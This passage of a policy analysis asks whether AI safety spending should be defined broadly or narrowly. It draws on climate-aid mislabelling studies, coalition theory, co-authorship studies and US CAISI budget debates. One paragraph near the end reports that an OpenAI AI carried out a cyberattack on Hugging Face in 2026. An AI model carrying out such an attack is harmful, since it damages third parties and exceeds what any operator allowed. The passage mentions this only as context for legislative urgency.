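They also found the opposite error. Donors had failed to label 12,238 climate-related projects, more than they had labelled in total. Most of these concerned adaptation, which the marker didn't officially cover at the time, but 3,254 concerned mitigation. A government that cared only about inflating its total would probably not have missed so many projects it could have counted honestly.

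The OECD objected to the early studies, including Michaelowa and Michaelowa's, arguing that keywords can't capture everything that helps with climate change and that donors may know more about a project than its public description reveals. Weikmans and colleagues avoided the keyword problem by reading every description, though they read each one only once and had no better access to project files. They replied that the OECD's own rules require a project's documentation to state the adaptation objective explicitly. That reply works well for judging whether donors followed the rules but less well for judging whether the money helped anyone adapt, so the 66% is stronger evidence of bad labelling than of useless projects.

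### Were donors trying to win votes?

The three studies give no clear answer. Michaelowa and Michaelowa found that each additional percentage point of green-party seats in a donor's parliament raised the share of its aid projects with a climate label by about 0.1 percentage points, whatever the projects' content. They describe the political effects as relatively small, but donors labelled only 1.6% of all projects, so 0.1 points means about 6% more labels. The effect was not statistically significant in two of their six regressions.

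Left-wing governments mislabelled less. A complete switch from a right-wing to a left-wing cabinet lowered the labelled share by 0.5 to 1 percentage points in most regressions, which is a lot compared with 1.6%. Michaelowa and Michaelowa suspect that left-wing governments did more real climate work and had less need to pretend, but they couldn't test this with aid data.

Bayramoglu and colleagues found no detectable effect of green votes on mislabelling when they assumed that the effect was the same in every donor country. When they let it vary with national income, green votes did increase mislabelling, but the effect was smaller in richer countries. Higher unemployment was also associated with more mislabelling, whereas Michaelowa and Michaelowa had found no effect of unemployment. The income and unemployment results both fit the idea that governments relabel when they can't afford new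 projects. But government debt and income per person had no clear effect of their own in the main analysis, so the evidence only partly supports this idea.

Carelessness and confusion explain much of the mislabelling. Michaelowa and Michaelowa found less mislabelling in countries with more effective bureaucracies, as did Bayramoglu and colleagues. Weikmans and colleagues found that most of the mislabelled projects were environmental projects of another kind, which suggests that aid staff didn't understand what adaptation meant. They didn't test electoral motives, but they cite Michaelowa and Michaelowa's results and think political pressure could lead to systematic over-reporting.

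These studies show that donors' climate totals were far too high, but not that donors inflated them deliberately. If the same is true of AI, a suspiciously large AI safety total may result from an official classifying hundreds of grants too quickly.

Loose labels for secondary aims seem especially prone to inflation. In 2012, donors claimed adaptation as the principal objective of 1,393 projects and as a "significant", or secondary, objective of 3,807. Weikmans and colleagues found 874 and 443 such projects, respectively. According to Devex's *Study highlights rise in climate finance for non-climate projects*, aid with the "principal" label grew by 195% between 2009 and 2021, while aid with the "significant" label grew by 1,010%, though from a much smaller base. The equivalent in AI would be counting grants with only a secondary or tertiary safety aim, as the highest estimate of NSF's spending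 on trustworthy AI does.

Mislabelling also makes it hard to tell whether governments have changed what they fund. The Center for Global Development, a think tank that works on global poverty, found that the share of aid to the least developed countries with a mitigation label rose from under 1% in 2006 to about 8% in 2018. Total aid didn't rise notably, so it concluded that donors had probably shifted resources towards mitigation. But if half the labels are wrong, most of the rise may have come from changes in how donors labelled their aid.

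### Why a broad count can be honest

A government that regards discrimination as a safety problem can count fairness research as AI safety without over-reporting. In its 2023 announcement, the White House described its AI policy as protecting "people's rights and safety", and it listed an executive order against algorithmic discrimination along with its work on cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Singapore AI Safety Institute tests whether models work fairly in different languages and cultures. Both governments could include fairness grants in an AI safety total consistently with their own policies. Excluding the grants would require a narrower definition that neither government had endorsed.

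The Center for Global Development makes a similar defence of broad counting in climate aid. It calls a broad definition of adaptation "utterly justifiable" because economic development helps people cope with a changing climate. It made this point while criticising the World Bank for changing project labels without warning users. Unlike a broad definition alone, an unannounced change of definition misleads people who compare this year's total with last year's.

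The weakness of this defence is that any government can claim to believe in a broad definition just before it publishes a total. One test is whether the government also applies the definition when doing so is inconvenient. If its safety institute devotes scarce staff time to bias, and its regulators treat a biased lending model as unsafe, then it does consider fairness part of safety. If fairness comes up only when officials add up the money, they probably chose the definition for the total it produces. A government could also avoid most of the suspicion by publishing totals under several definitions.

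Some spending wouldn't qualify as AI safety spending even under a sincere broad definition. NSF describes the purpose of the 2023 farming and forestry institute as cutting emissions and supporting rural economies, so counting all of its budget would be over-reporting by any standard in use.

### What carries over to AI safety

The conditions for relabelling are much the same in both fields. Public AI grants have no agreed safety label, outsiders rarely check how officials classify them, and counting existing grants costs less than funding new ones. If the climate results are a guide, mislabelling should be worst where budgets are tight, administration is weak and a project can qualify even if safety is only a minor aim.

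The climate percentages shouldn't be applied to AI safety, mainly because climate donors had targets to meet. In addition to donors' $100 billion pledge, *What Counts as Climate* recounts that the World Bank set its own targets for climate projects while its richest shareholders pressed it to do more. Its climate portfolio then grew significantly. The Center for Global Development (2023) later reported that several hundred of the 2,047 projects the bank had labelled as mitigation appeared to have little to do with it. No comparable target obliges governments to spend a set amount on AI safety. Counting another $10 million of arguably relevant grants can improve a press release, but it doesn't help a country meet a commitment. There should therefore be less deliberate inflation than in climate aid. A binding target would change that, and its advocates would first need to agree on a definition.

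A target also gives outsiders a reason to check. Developing countries expect to receive climate finance, so they dispute the totals. According to Carbon Brief's *COP29*, India's finance ministry once produced an estimate 26 times smaller than the OECD's by counting only money already paid out from funds it considered new and additional. AI safety spending has no such recipients and no shared database where donors label each grant. Governments may inflate their AI safety totals less often, but the inflation would be harder to detect.

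Relabelling other spending as "AI safety" to raise the total makes sense only while the label is popular. The US and the UK removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. A government that sees "AI safety" as a political liability has a reason to describe its safety research as security or reliability research, which would make its official total too low.

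## Does a broad definition win the support of present-harm advocates?

There is little evidence that a broad definition of AI safety has led present-harm advocates to support AI safety spending. In principle it could, because a bill that funds both fairness research and frontier-risk research gives advocates of each a reason to back it. But some present-harm advocates reject the safety label however broadly it is defined, and the best-known US coalitions on AI were mostly about regulation and had no shared definition of safety.

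### How a vague term can unite a coalition

In 2016, the policy scholars Béland and Cox gave the name "coalition magnets" to ideas that bring together groups with different interests. Their examples are sustainability, social inclusion and solidarity. Each group can read its own aims into such an idea because it is ambiguous, much like Wang's "boundary object". An environmentalist can support sustainable forestry to protect a forest, and a timber company can support it to have trees to cut in 50 years. For an ambiguous idea to build a coalition, someone also has to reframe the issue, get influential people to endorse the idea, and use it to draw in former opponents or people who hadn't cared before.

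Mohun Himmelweit and Lee (2022), in *Ideas, Coalition Magnets and Policy Change*, used this theory to explain why early childcare reforms went further in Germany and South Korea than in England and Japan. In Germany, social democrats wanted gender equality and less poverty, employers wanted to keep skilled women at work, and conservatives hoped for a higher birth rate. Expanding childcare could serve all these aims, and a conservative family minister sped up the expansion that social democrats had started. Neither England nor Japan developed a comparable coalition. English ministers made separate cases for early education and for childcare, while the Japanese government presented childcare mainly as a remedy for the low birth rate.

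This comparison covers only four countries and relies largely on policy documents, so other differences between the countries could explain part of the result. The enrolment figures don't fit perfectly either. Between 2005 and 2018, the share of children under three in childcare rose from 17% to 38% in Germany, but it also doubled in Japan, from 16% to 32%.

A coalition for AI safety research is harder to hold together than one for childcare. One nursery place can help a mother, her employer and a government worried about the birth rate. But a grant for the lending method does nothing for someone worried about losing control of AI. A broad AI safety budget therefore mostly funds separate projects for each group and leaves the groups to argue over their shares.

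Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed another basis for cooperation between people worried about near-term and long-term AI problems. They borrowed the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where it means an agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. Such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They suit urgent practical problems when nobody expects to settle the underlying dispute soon. Stix and Maas give policies against AI-generated disinformation as one example. People focused on near-term problems might support them to protect the next election, while people focused on long-term problems might support them because a society that can't agree on facts would handle a future catastrophe badly.

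Stix and Maas admit that these agreements can be brittle, because the parties haven't examined where their reasons diverge and so don't know when the agreement will break down. Agreeing too early can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. They consider the worst outcome to be an agreement on a vague principle such as "responsible AI development", which produces no policy and makes the remaining disagreements harder to discuss.

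That last warning is a reason to doubt that a broad definition is the right approach. A coalition magnet depends on a vague term, but Stix and Maas want concrete policies, with only the reasons for them left vague. A budget with one line for testing advanced models and another for measuring discrimination in lending software would meet their standard, even if it didn't call both "AI safety".

### Counting the votes

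Suppose a legislature has 100 members and a bill needs 51 votes. Thirty members support funding research on frontier risks, and another 25 support funding research on present harms. Neither group can pass a bill alone. A bill that funds both kinds of research as "AI safety" starts with 55 votes and passes unless the broader label drives away five or more.

Members of either group could leave the coalition. Some of the 30 may see frontier risk as a national security issue and refuse to vote for fairness research, especially now that politicians attack AI safety as "woke". Some of the 25 may suspect that whichever agency receives the money will spend nearly all of it on advanced models. The sponsors could reassure the 25 by guaranteeing a share for present harms, but increasing one group's guaranteed share gives the other less reason to stay.

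The total of 55 votes also assumes that no member belongs to both groups. If five members support both kinds of research, the groups contain only 50 people, and the joint bill fails even if no one leaves. But the wider label might attract some of the 45 members who belong to neither group, for example because they want to protect their constituents from AI-assisted fraud. If three of them join, the bill can lose seven of its original supporters and still pass.

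The two groups could also trade votes without sharing a label. If the 30 vote for a fairness programme and the 25 vote for a frontier-risk programme in return, each programme gets 55 votes. Whichever group gets its programme first might break its promise, but the sponsors can avoid this by putting both programmes into one bill under separate names. So the broad label adds votes only if some members would support "AI safety" but not the same two programmes listed separately. There doesn't seem to be any research on how many legislators think this way.

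### How separate the two research communities are

Present-harm advocates would presumably be easier to win over if they already worked with safety researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines how often the two groups write papers together. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers published by twelve AI conferences from 2020 to 2025 for keywords typical of safety research or of ethics research, which covers most work on present harms. They then used a language model to discard papers that matched a keyword but belonged to neither field. Of the 6,442 papers left, about 45% matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both.

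Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers. They found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors stayed within one field. If researchers had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, roughly half of the links would have done so. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% with the field labels shuffled at random.

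The 83.1% probably exaggerates the separation. Just over half of the 4,564 authors were classed as "mixed" because they had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stayed within their field, and these two figures give exactly 83.1% if the network contains only two groups. The calculation therefore seems to either exclude the mixed authors or assign each of them to a side. Excluding them would remove the people most likely to connect the two fields. The measure is also somewhat circular, because co-authors share at least one paper and so share keywords that determine their labels.

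Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, and they conclude that cooperation depends on a handful of people. But the figure was still 52.9% after they shuffled the labels, so most of this concentration arises because a few researchers have many co-authors, whatever their field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied how AI ethics and AI safety papers engage with each other's field. They compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection, labs and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper on how directly it engages with the other field and how far it combines the ideas of both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves. They sorted the papers into four forms of engagement,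 leaving out 19 whose full text wasn't online.

| Form of engagement | Typical behaviour | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other field | 32 |
| Disengagement | Not discussing the other field's positions | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Acknowledging the other field but working separately | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Working on shared problems while stating the disagreements | 59 |

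Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they also count papers that never mention the other field. A researcher explaining why a vision model fails in snow has no particular reason to discuss the politics of AI ethics. The figure is therefore good evidence that researchers rarely write about the other field, but not that they would refuse to share a budget with it.

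Open hostility is rare in these papers. About 1.5% of ethics papers and 0.3% of safety papers are confrontational. The real level of hostility may be higher because the study didn't cover social media or online forums, where researchers can be ruder than in conference papers.

A funding coalition would need only compartmentalised coexistence, not critical bridging, since each field could take its share of the money and leave the other alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that this can help divergent groups build broad coalitions, but warn that people may use the other side's concerns as cover without changing their own priorities. That is close to what some present-harm advocates fear.

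### Why some present-harm advocates refuse the label

On 1 November 2023, Vice President Harris called on governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity and threats to vulnerable groups. The White House had apparently given present-harm advocates a broad definition of AI safety. Two weeks later, *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) urged them to resist it. Chen is policy director of Data & Society, a nonprofit that studies how technology affects society.

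Chen worries that the word "safety" limits what people can ask for. Suppose a union wants an employer to stop monitoring its staff with AI. If officials treat this as a safety problem, they will tend to offer audits, standards and reporting requirements. These may make the monitoring more accurate or less biased, but the monitoring continues. The union's demand was structural because it concerned the employer's power over its workers, not the software's performance. Fairness research can have the same limit. The lending method makes decisions less biased, but it doesn't address whether lenders should hold so much data about applicants.

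His precedent comes from *The First Civil Right*, a book by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and described this as a right to safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made violence by the police and prisons look legitimate so long as officials followed the law. Reformers modernised police bureaucracy instead of reducing violence, and the number of Americans in prison later grew greatly.

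Chen's objection would still apply if fairness research received the entire budget. A guaranteed share for fairness research would at least partly answer a more familiar complaint, that attention to existential risk draws funding and talent away from helping people whom AI is already harming.

Chen's argument relies heavily on one historical analogy, though, and Chen doesn't identify a demand that present-harm advocates have already lost by accepting the safety label. An organisation can take money for bias research and still campaign for limits on data collection. Audits would be just as limited if the government funded them as "trustworthy AI", so much of the objection is to technical research as a remedy rather than to the safety label. The argument is most convincing for small organisations, where someone who spends the week on a standards committee can't spend it campaigning. Not all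 present-harm advocates agree with Chen. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, has argued for a broad definition.

Civil rights groups also have a more practical reason to avoid the label, since calling their work AI safety may bring them new opponents. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* quotes Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability. She said that policymakers either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it, and that this polarisation weakens policy when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

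### What the two sides could share

The main reply to this refusal is that both sides need many of the same methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields study how to explain a model's behaviour, how to learn what people value, and whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. Among the 163 papers that weren't disengaged, about three-quarters in each field discussed what evidence should support claims about safety. Better tests of benchmark validity would help both people who check hiring tools for bias and people who check whether a model can help build a weapon.

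Roytburg and Miller propose joint tests that would require a model both to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. Teams funded by separate grants can miss conflicts between these goals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier research showing that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. A safety team that measured only toxicity would count such a method as a success.

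However, a broad budget wouldn't necessarily fund work that the two fields share. None of the 59 critical bridging papers dealt with robustness and resistance to attack, compared with about 20% of disengaged papers. Robustness was also one of the larger trustworthy AI categories in the Federation of American Scientists' sample of NSF grants. The two fields overlap most often in work on making AI follow human values, but their researchers disagree about whose values to use and whether anyone can combine them into a single target.

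Grants might make cooperation easier. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants. Technical researchers tended to value such research less and to collaborate less across disciplines. The main practical obstacles were a lack of time, funding and access to participants, which grants could reduce. But the survey recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together, so researchers elsewhere may well be less willing to cooperate.

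The two groups share methods, so they don't have to compete for every dollar. But this overlap does little to resolve Chen's objection, because the shared methods are largely audits and evaluations, the same remedies he expects the safety label to leave people with.

### Which coalitions have formed

The two camps agree on more than their public arguments suggest. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that both doubt technology companies' commitment to ethics, want stronger regulation and support many of the same policies. If they are right, coalitions will probably form around particular policies, with or without a common label.

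The closest case to a vote on AI safety spending is the campaign for the US AI Safety Institute, which needed public money. In 2024, technology companies, universities and nonprofits signed joint letters urging Congress to support it. The signatories didn't need to share a definition of safety, because they were supporting an existing organisation with a programme of work. That programme covered both tests of advanced models and research on AI-generated content, so people with different concerns could find something in it to support. A company could also sign because it preferred one set of national tests to many. The letters are therefore compatible with the theory that breadth wins allies, but it is unclear from them whether a narrower programme would have had fewer signatories.

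In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Opponents of the moratorium didn't need to agree on what safety meant, because each could defend the laws they cared about, whether on children, deepfakes, discrimination or frontier models. It is also easier to unite people against a proposal than behind one, since they don't have to agree on an alternative. The vote concerned regulation, and one can't infer from it that 99 senators, or even 51, would fund AI safety research under any definition.

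*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of 2026 has the most varied supporters. They include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. The organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for its warnings about existential risk, helped to coordinate it. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, its 34 principles fall into five groups: human control over AI, limits on the power any one group can gain from it, protection for human relationships and experience, people's freedom to make their own choices, and company accountability for harm.

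These themes concern how companies and governments should behave, so the declaration is mainly about regulation. None of them mentions safety or research funding.

The declaration looks like a coalition magnet, but its vague term is "pro-human". A teachers' union can read that as protecting jobs, a religious group as defending human dignity, and a safety researcher as keeping AI under control. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that these allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. It also reports that research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers focused on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among potential concerns about AI. The organisers therefore had good reason to build their coalition around a different term.

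Endorsing principles is also much easier than dividing a budget. When the Project Liberty Institute signed, it added that some provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration before they could become policy. Stix and Maas warned of this weakness in agreements on broad principles. Although unions have long worried about what AI is already doing to their members, most of the named supporters aren't the fairness and privacy researchers whose grants a broad count would include. A spending bill would force the coalition to decide how much those researchers should get, which the declaration leaves open.

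## Does a narrow definition make a stronger case for frontier-risk funding?

A narrow definition makes it easier to argue that governments neglect frontier risk, and harder for governments to respond by relabelling old grants. It is much less clear that a narrow definition brings in more money. The best-known call for safety funding used a broad definition, and the main US centre for testing advanced AI has received the same $10 million a year through changes of government, name and remit.

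### What a small total proves

The hypothetical government described earlier spends $20 million a year testing advanced models. Its AI safety spending totals $100 million under a broad definition, but only $20 million under a narrow one, plus any robustness grants that deal with the most advanced models. Researchers who want another $20 million for testing would much rather base their case on the narrow total.

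Neglect matters economically because funders tend to pick the best projects first, so each extra dollar buys less as a field grows. If two problems are equally serious and equally hard, another $20 million should do more good in the field that has $20 million than in the one that has $100 million.

A narrow request is also harder to satisfy without funding the intended work. A minister who promises to double "AI safety" spending can add fairness grants to the total, but one who promises to double the number of models tested for help with biological weapons has to pay for more tests, and anyone can later ask how many took place. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* contains a promise of this kind. NIST expects to publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase it requests for CAISI, and four without it.

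A narrow definition has limits, because "frontier" can also be interpreted broadly. One aim of the same request is to promote free speech and American values, which has no obvious connection with severe harm.

A small public total doesn't prove neglect either, because governments aren't the only funders. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants to get institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. AI companies also pay for their own safety research. A finance ministry could reasonably argue that others already fund the field. The best reply is probably that a government needs its own staff to check what companies claim about their models, but this supports funding a public testing centre rather than frontier-risk grants in general.

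The low starting point can also weaken the case for more funding. Another $20 million would double a $20 million programme, which may appeal to a minister who wants an impressive announcement but probably not to the officials responsible for controlling spending.

### The argument over the name

Some of the people most worried about extinction wanted a narrow term for reasons that had little to do with budgets. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), a Semafor news article, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than a decade, wanted one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and another for making banks' lending software fair. He said that "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently".

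Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, thought people should name the specific thing that worries them, so that someone concerned about deepfakes talks about deepfakes. Yudkowsky wanted to separate two projects, whereas Aguirre's advice would leave little use for an umbrella term. Aguirre's version is more practical for a budget, since a line for "evaluating models for biological misuse" can be written without a theory of safety.

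Albergotti sided with them. He compared a broad AI safety agency to a workplace safety regulator that also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. He also thought grouping bioweapons with the diversity of AI-generated images would expose both issues to toxic politics. Someone who attended a White House AI advisory committee meeting that week similarly feared that conservatives would come to hear "AI safety" as "woke AI".

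Alondra Nelson, who favours a broad definition, replied that the academic researchers and technology companies' trust and safety teams who built the field had always understood safety broadly. She said the UK had tried to narrow the definition in late 2023, when it announced an institute for technical issues with future advanced systems. According to Nelson, the US had kept the older meaning, which covered fraud against older people, surveillance of workers and young people's mental health. She pointed out that these issues had some support in both parties.

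Both histories could be right, because Nelson was describing research on harmful algorithms, which people can do for years without calling it AI safety, while her opponents were describing the phrase itself. Yudkowsky also guessed that researchers on bias were broadening the term to "kill anti-extinction efforts". He offered no evidence for that motive in the article, and it fits badly with David Krueger's recollection that people worried about extinction chose a broad term themselves, to look respectable.

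The prediction about politics was more accurate. The US institute dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. But a narrow definition wouldn't have kept the field out of politics, because the people worried about extinction also face political opposition. According to the Inquirer, political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump call them "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress.

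### A third of the research budget

The most prominent demand for safety funding came from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2023 paper by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues that *Science* published in May 2024. It called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on a list of research problems and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". To show how far behind the field was, it stated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety.

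The 3% and 33% figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of papers and the second is a share of money. The papers also come from everywhere, while the demand is addressed to particular funders, some of whom may already spend much more than 3%.

The definitions also differ, though less than the wording suggests. The target is clearly broad, since it covers ethical use and its list of research problems includes reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations that AI affects. The lending method would plausibly count towards the third. The baseline looks narrower because it mentions only safety, but it rests on two sources with different scopes. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* covers only three areas and defines the field as work on unintended behaviour in AI systems. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which is part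 of CSET at Georgetown, uses a broad definition that includes bias but leaves out some work that could count as research on ethical use, such as most privacy research. The target is therefore broader than the baseline, which makes the gap look somewhat larger than it would if both used one definition.

The Federation of American Scientists' figures for NSF's computing grants show how much the definition can matter. The table gives the increase needed to reach a third from each starting point.

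| What counts at the start | Share | Increase needed to reach a third |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety papers, worldwide | 1 to 3% of papers | 11 to 33 times |
| NSF grants mainly about robustness | About 6% of money | Almost 6 times |
| NSF grants mainly about trustworthy AI | 10 to 15% of money | 2 to 3 times |
| NSF grants with any trustworthy-AI aim | About 18% of money | Just under 2 times |

If ethical use counts towards the target, one of the last two rows is the fairer starting point for NSF. The directorate would then have had to double or triple its share, which is still a large increase, but one an official could imagine achieving, partly by relabelling.

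The amount of money needed to meet a percentage target also depends on the budget it applies to. NIST's request for fiscal 2027 would give CAISI, a single testing centre, $27 million of the $73 million for all of the agency's AI work, or 37%. NIST could then claim to have met the demand for a third, although a third of NSF's AI budget would be about ten times as much money.

The publisher's press release, which appears in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, describes the one-third share as money for "assessing and mitigating risks" and leaves out ethical use. A journalist who read only the release would have reported a much more specific demand than the paper made.

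The breadth seems to have been deliberate. Bengio and colleagues argued that society doesn't have to choose between addressing present and emerging harms, because the two often have similar causes and solutions. So although they were mainly worried about extreme risks, they asked for funding for the wider field. No public funder appears to have adopted the target, so we can't tell from it whether breadth helped.

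### Ten million dollars, three years running

CAISI is the closest thing the US has to a test of the narrow case, since most of its work concerns the most advanced models. Congress gave it $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its total resources this year at about $15 million, because the centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

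Several proposals would raise the budget, but their effects would be very different because Congress usually funds a programme in two steps. An authorisation law sets up the programme and states how much Congress may spend on it. An appropriation law provides the money. A programme authorised to receive $20 million may get $10 million, or nothing. NIST's money comes from the annual appropriations act for commerce, justice and science (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, 2026).

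| Amount a year | What it is | Position in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2024 to 2026 | The current level |
| $20 million | Authorisation in H.R. 9363 | Approved in committee |
| $27 million | Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | Before Congress |
| $100 million | Proposed amendment to H.R. 9363 | Withdrawn |

H.R. 9363 would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient. He offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, admitting nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman and its senior Democrat both favoured a higher figure.

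Transformer gives another reason why the amendment failed. Two people familiar with the talks told the publication that a procedural rule stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI. They said the rule blocked the larger sums before anyone formally introduced them, which doesn't quite match Roll Call's account. In either account, members could support $100 million in June without having to find the money.

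The appropriators, who decide the funding, were less united. The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill for these agencies in May by 32 votes to 28, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)* in the newsletter fedbudgetguy. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) reports that the bill gives NIST about $1 billion, a cut of $160 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill covering NIST in November. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for the agency and doesn't mention CAISI.

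Neither bill was law by the middle of that month. The government was running on a temporary law that expires on 11 December, and the Senate committee's chair hadn't announced a meeting to debate the bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Temporary laws usually keep agencies' funding near the previous year's level. H.R. 9363 doesn't appear to have reached a vote in the full House either.

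### What persuaded people?

The narrower definition by itself seems to have had little effect on funding. In early 2024, as Albergotti noted, the centre's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. By 2026 it concentrated on the capabilities and security of advanced models. Its appropriation was $10 million in both years.

Neither NIST nor Obernolte argued that frontier risk was neglected when they proposed more money in 2026. NIST justified its request by citing America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", cyber, chemical and biological threats, and the need to examine Chinese models. The justification doesn't contain the word "safety" or any estimate of how little the country spends on frontier risk. Obernolte argued that CAISI had too many duties for its budget. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser,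 told Congress that the centre has to recruit experts who could easily earn more at a company.

The language of security and competition probably helped with this administration. CAISI was the only programme whose funding would rise under a request that would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, mostly by ending one-off projects and support for small manufacturers. But NIST also described quantum research and biotechnology as critical to American leadership, and it proposed to cut them by 32% and 35%, so the language can't have been enough on its own. H.R. 9363 would rename the centre again, with "Security" in the title.

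The other possible explanation is incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that provides AI tools, and Obernolte told a hearing the next day that the attack underscored the urgency of CAISI's mission. But the attack can't explain either figure, because he had proposed $100 million the month before and NIST had made its request in the spring. It may still affect the final appropriation, and earlier alarms may have mattered more. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that awareness of cyber risks and the government's chaotic response to Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted lawmakers to discuss a stronger role for the centre.

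The change of remit, the security language and the alarming news all came within about two years, in one country, so nobody can confidently separate their effects. The arguments on record concern a particular centre's workload, staff and targets. They support the view that a precise purpose helps, but they don't show that a small national total persuaded anyone.

Lawmakers also did not insist on a narrow purpose. At the same June meeting, the House Science Committee approved bills on tracing the origin of digital content and on training people to build trustworthy AI systems. Roll Call reports that most of the bills passed unanimously.

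### The British budget

The UK spends far more on its institute than the US spends on CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of UK AISI's annual budget. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios differ mainly because Transformer includes the loan, which brings CAISI's total to $15 million. The two accounts roughly agree on the UK budget, implying about $80 million and $90 million respectively. Both comparisons come from journalists, and the British government's accounts would be a better source for an exact total.

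Comparing two countries is not enough to show that a narrow definition of safety leads to more funding. The UK, which Nelson named as the country that narrowed the term, does have the larger budget. But the two countries also have different budget processes and political systems, and the British institute has closer ties to the rest of its government, with a technology chief who advises the prime minister on AI. The comparison is better evidence that $10 million is low for the job than that any definition would raise that amount.

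### What a narrow case costs

A small field is easier to dismiss. In December 2023, while NIST was setting up the institute that became CAISI, leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the agency to question the quality of AI safety research and point out that the field hadn't settled its definitions. If officials share that view, a low total looks to them like sensible caution about a field that isn't ready for the money, rather than neglect.

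The complaint about definitions had some basis. The Emerging Technology Observatory found no authoritative journal of AI safety, no single category for it in the leading research repositories and no widely accepted standard for what belongs in the field. This weakens a broad request at least as much as a narrow one, and applicants can partly answer the complaint by saying exactly which research the money would fund. The complaint about quality is harder to answer when the request is narrow. Applicants making a broad request can cite results from older fields such as robustness and fairness, while research on controlling systems that don't exist yet has few results. The same committee's unanimous vote in 2026 suggests that it found a testing centre easier to support than a research field, although its membership and the technology had changed by then.

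A politician who asks for money solely to prevent extinction also starts at a disadvantage with the public. In the Seismic Foundation's research, existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. The finding is more believable because the foundation works on AI safety and would presumably have preferred the opposite result.

Voters can put existential risk last and still want the government to spend $100 million on it, just as people who rarely think about earthquakes may want building codes. Frontier risk also includes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, which many people may find easier to imagine than extinction. An advocate could keep the budget narrow and describe it in terms of these threats, as NIST did.

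### Paying for research that stays secret

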